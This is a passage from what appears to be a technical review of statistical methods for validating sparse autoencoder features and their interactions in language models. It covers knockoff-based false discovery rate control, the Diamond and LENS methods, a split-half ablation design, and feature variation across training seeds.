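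Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 features on the small model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. From the 512 features with the highest average activation, the method selected 129 at a target FDR of 0.1. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of highly active features encode information relevant to the task and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

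The FDR guarantee for the 129 selected features may not hold, because it requires that swapping any feature with its knockoff leave the joint distribution unchanged. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same averages and covariances as the features. SAE activations are never negative and mostly zero, whereas a Gaussian variable takes negative values and is almost never exactly zero. The third-ranked feature, for example, is inactive on 95% of the inputs, so it is easy to distinguish from its knockoff. The true FDR could therefore be higher or lower than 0.1. One way to check is to keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from a few known features, and count the false selections.

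Even with perfect knockoffs, the FDR is an average over repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 discoveries could be false. Enkhbayar used only one random seed, and because knockoffs are random, another seed would give a somewhat different list. Enkhbayar also reported accuracy only on the training sentences.

The claim about the other 383 features doesn't follow. The method limits false selections but not omissions, and it tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. If five features all mark praise, each may add too little beyond the other four to be selected. Enkhbayar also describes features with strongly negative $W_j$ as actively misleading, but useless features produce negative values by chance, and the method relies on those values to estimate its false selections.

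Seven of the study's ten top-ranked features are active on more than half of the inputs. Mining would usually exclude such dense features, so the study provides little evidence about the sparser features that mining targets. It also tests single features against human labels, not combinations of features against the model's output.

### Knockoffs for interactions

Chen, Jiang and colleagues extended knockoffs to pairs of features in a method called Diamond, which followed *DeepROCK* (2023), a method for deep networks. Diamond trains a model on the original features and their knockoffs, then scores every pair of columns with an existing interaction measure, such as one based on second derivatives.

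Pairs with knockoffs are too weak a comparison for these raw scores. Two features that are each important tend to get a high score as a pair even when they don't interact, while knockoffs are unimportant and get low scores. Diamond therefore uses flexible curves to predict each pair's score from the importance of its two members, and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

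It estimates the FDR at a threshold $t$ by

$$\frac{(\text{pairs with at least one knockoff}) - 2 \times (\text{pairs of two knockoffs})}{\text{pairs of original features}} ,$$

counting only pairs that score at least $t$. If 50 original pairs pass along with 14 that contain a knockoff, 3 of which consist of two knockoffs, the estimate is $(14 - 6)/50 = 0.16$. The subtraction is needed because a false pair of two useless features has two counterparts with one knockoff and one counterpart with two, and $2 - 1$ gives the single false pair.

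Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested Diamond on ten artificial functions with 30 features, of which only the first ten mattered. At a target of 0.2, Diamond controlled the FDR with every type of model, including networks poorly suited to the data. It failed to do so without the step that removes the separate effects. Permutation p-values also failed to control the FDR, whether combined with Benjamini-Hochberg or Benjamini-Yekutieli.

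In reported simulations, Diamond also controlled the false discovery rate with deliberately invalid knockoffs, made by shuffling each feature's values among the samples. This offers little reassurance for SAE features, because the simulated features were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. When features are independent, a shuffled copy is a nearly perfect knockoff, so the test hardly violated the assumption that knockoffs are valid.

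On real data, the true interactions are only partly known. In a dataset of 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit-fly embryos, three of Diamond's top five interactions matched known physical interactions between proteins when it used a plain neural network or decision trees, and all five did when it used a transformer. Some of the remaining pairs seemed to interact indirectly, through a third protein. Diamond can't distinguish these from direct interactions. It also handles only pairs, and it tends to overestimate the FDR, which makes it miss some real interactions.

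Diamond would be hard to use on an SAE because, with 16,384 features and as many knockoffs, it would have to score about 537 million pairs instead of 1,740. It also finds interactions in a new model, which it trains to predict the output from the features, whereas ablation tests the language model itself. The new model may combine the features differently from the language model.

### Mining on one half, testing on the other

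A two-stage design avoids most of these difficulties. It mines one half of the text for candidates and tests them by joint ablation on the other half. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) applies a similar idea to models of tabular data. Its method, LENS, trains two models on separate parts of the data and checks how much of each interaction in the first model reappears in the second. On French car-insurance data, the second model reproduced 78% of the first model's strongest interaction, between a vehicle's age and its brand, but only 3% of the fifth-ranked interaction, between age and region.

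Gao and Sun prove that this percentage alone is not a safe criterion, because both models can share a pattern too weak to matter. LENS therefore also requires a minimum strength, which includes a floor of 2% of the spread of the predictions, and applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction to all pairs. On the ten artificial functions, LENS found 91% of the interactions that moved the predictions by at least 2% of their spread and reported no false pairs. Diamond found 45% with the same type of model. This 2% threshold matches LENS's floor, which may favour LENS somewhat.

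A language model study has only one network, so new text takes the place of the second model. For example, a researcher might remove duplicates from the corpus and then split it by document, since splitting by token would put neighbouring, dependent tokens in both halves. The researcher mines the first half and fixes a list of 10,000 pairs. For each pair, they then find 50 documents in the second half where both features are active on the same token, and take one such token from each document. Pairs that were frequent only by luck mostly drop out at this step, because their features rarely occur together in new text. For the remaining pairs, the researcher measures the interaction on each chosen token, which takes four model runs per token.

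| | All pairs | 10,000 mined pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model runs, at 200 per pair | 27 billion | 2 million |
| Bonferroni threshold for p | $3.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Distance from the null value, in standard errors | 6.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the gain is in computing time. Lowering the threshold from 6.3 to 4.6 standard errors also helps, but only modestly.

Benjamini-Hochberg loosens the threshold further. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs interact and the test detects 80% of them. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold for p is about 0.009, and the list contains about 800 true findings and 80 false ones. To reach that detection rate with 50 documents per pair, the mean interaction must be about half its standard deviation across documents, compared with about 0.85 times under Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version divides the target FDR by 9.8, and is safer because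 many pairs share features or documents.

The null hypothesis needs more thought than the correction. Running the same four conditions twice gives the same interaction, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of documents. Normalisation alone gives almost every pair a small interaction, so with enough documents nearly every interaction would differ significantly from zero, and testing against zero would be useless. The sensible null hypothesis is that the average interaction is no larger than a floor, such as 0.1 logits, fixed before the second half is examined.

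The researcher must also choose the output and the scale in advance, or correct for every output and scale tried. At 10,000 tests per output, trying five outputs makes 50,000 tests. If the researcher adds a second test on the average absolute value to catch interactions that change sign, the correction must count those tests too.

Using separate halves of the text matters most if the mining used outputs. The pairs with the largest interaction contrasts in the first half rank highly partly by chance, and they would look strong again if tested on the same text. The design controls false claims about the 10,000 pairs, but a comparison with matched pairs of lower lift is still needed to tell whether mining works better than chance at finding interacting pairs.

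### A different seed, a different dictionary

A pair can pass all of these tests and still be missing from the next SAE someone trains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, and called it shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

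Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, on average about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. SAEs with larger dictionaries overlapped less, and Top-K SAEs overlapped less than ReLU SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty. Longer training increased the overlap, and features that fired more often were more likely to be shared.

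Itemsets are less likely to be shared than single features. If 42% of features are shared and the members of a set are shared independently, both members of a pair are shared 18% of the time and all three members of a triple 7% of the time. For the Llama SAEs, the figures are 9% and 3%. The rates should be somewhat higher for itemsets mined from frequent features.

More text makes a count or an average interaction more precise, but neither more text nor a correction for multiple tests can remove the results' dependence on the dictionary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and classifies variation between seeds as estimation error. Non-identifiability seems the better description when SAEs trained with different seeds reconstruct the activations equally well.

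A feature that is not shared across seeds is not a false discovery. Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared features have accurate descriptions, although shared ones score higher on average. If joint ablation shows that two directions interact, they do interact in the model, whichever seed produced them. But the claim that these two directions are the natural units of the computation does not carry over to other seeds.

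SAE features with similar directions can affect a model's output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model, then separately removed its partner from another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE, 12%, 41% or 70% of pairs passed. None passed after Li shuffled the partners among the features. In the 12% setting, only a fifth of the pairs had a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions, and about 40% of those failed.

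Feature splitting explains little of this. Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted combination of features from the other SAE, but successes rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560 in the best setting.

Nobody seems to have run this test on interactions, and single-feature results can't replace it. Two changes can pass Li's criterion even if they differ by half their size, and many interactions are much smaller than half of a single feature's effect. Both features in a pair could therefore pass even if their interaction is completely different in the second SAE. To test this directly, an experimenter would compute the four-condition interaction with each SAE on the same text and compare the two results by Li's criterion, with shuffled partners as the control. If a pair has no partners in the second SAE, the experimenter could still remove the two original directions from the model,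 but that would repeat the first experiment rather than replicate it.
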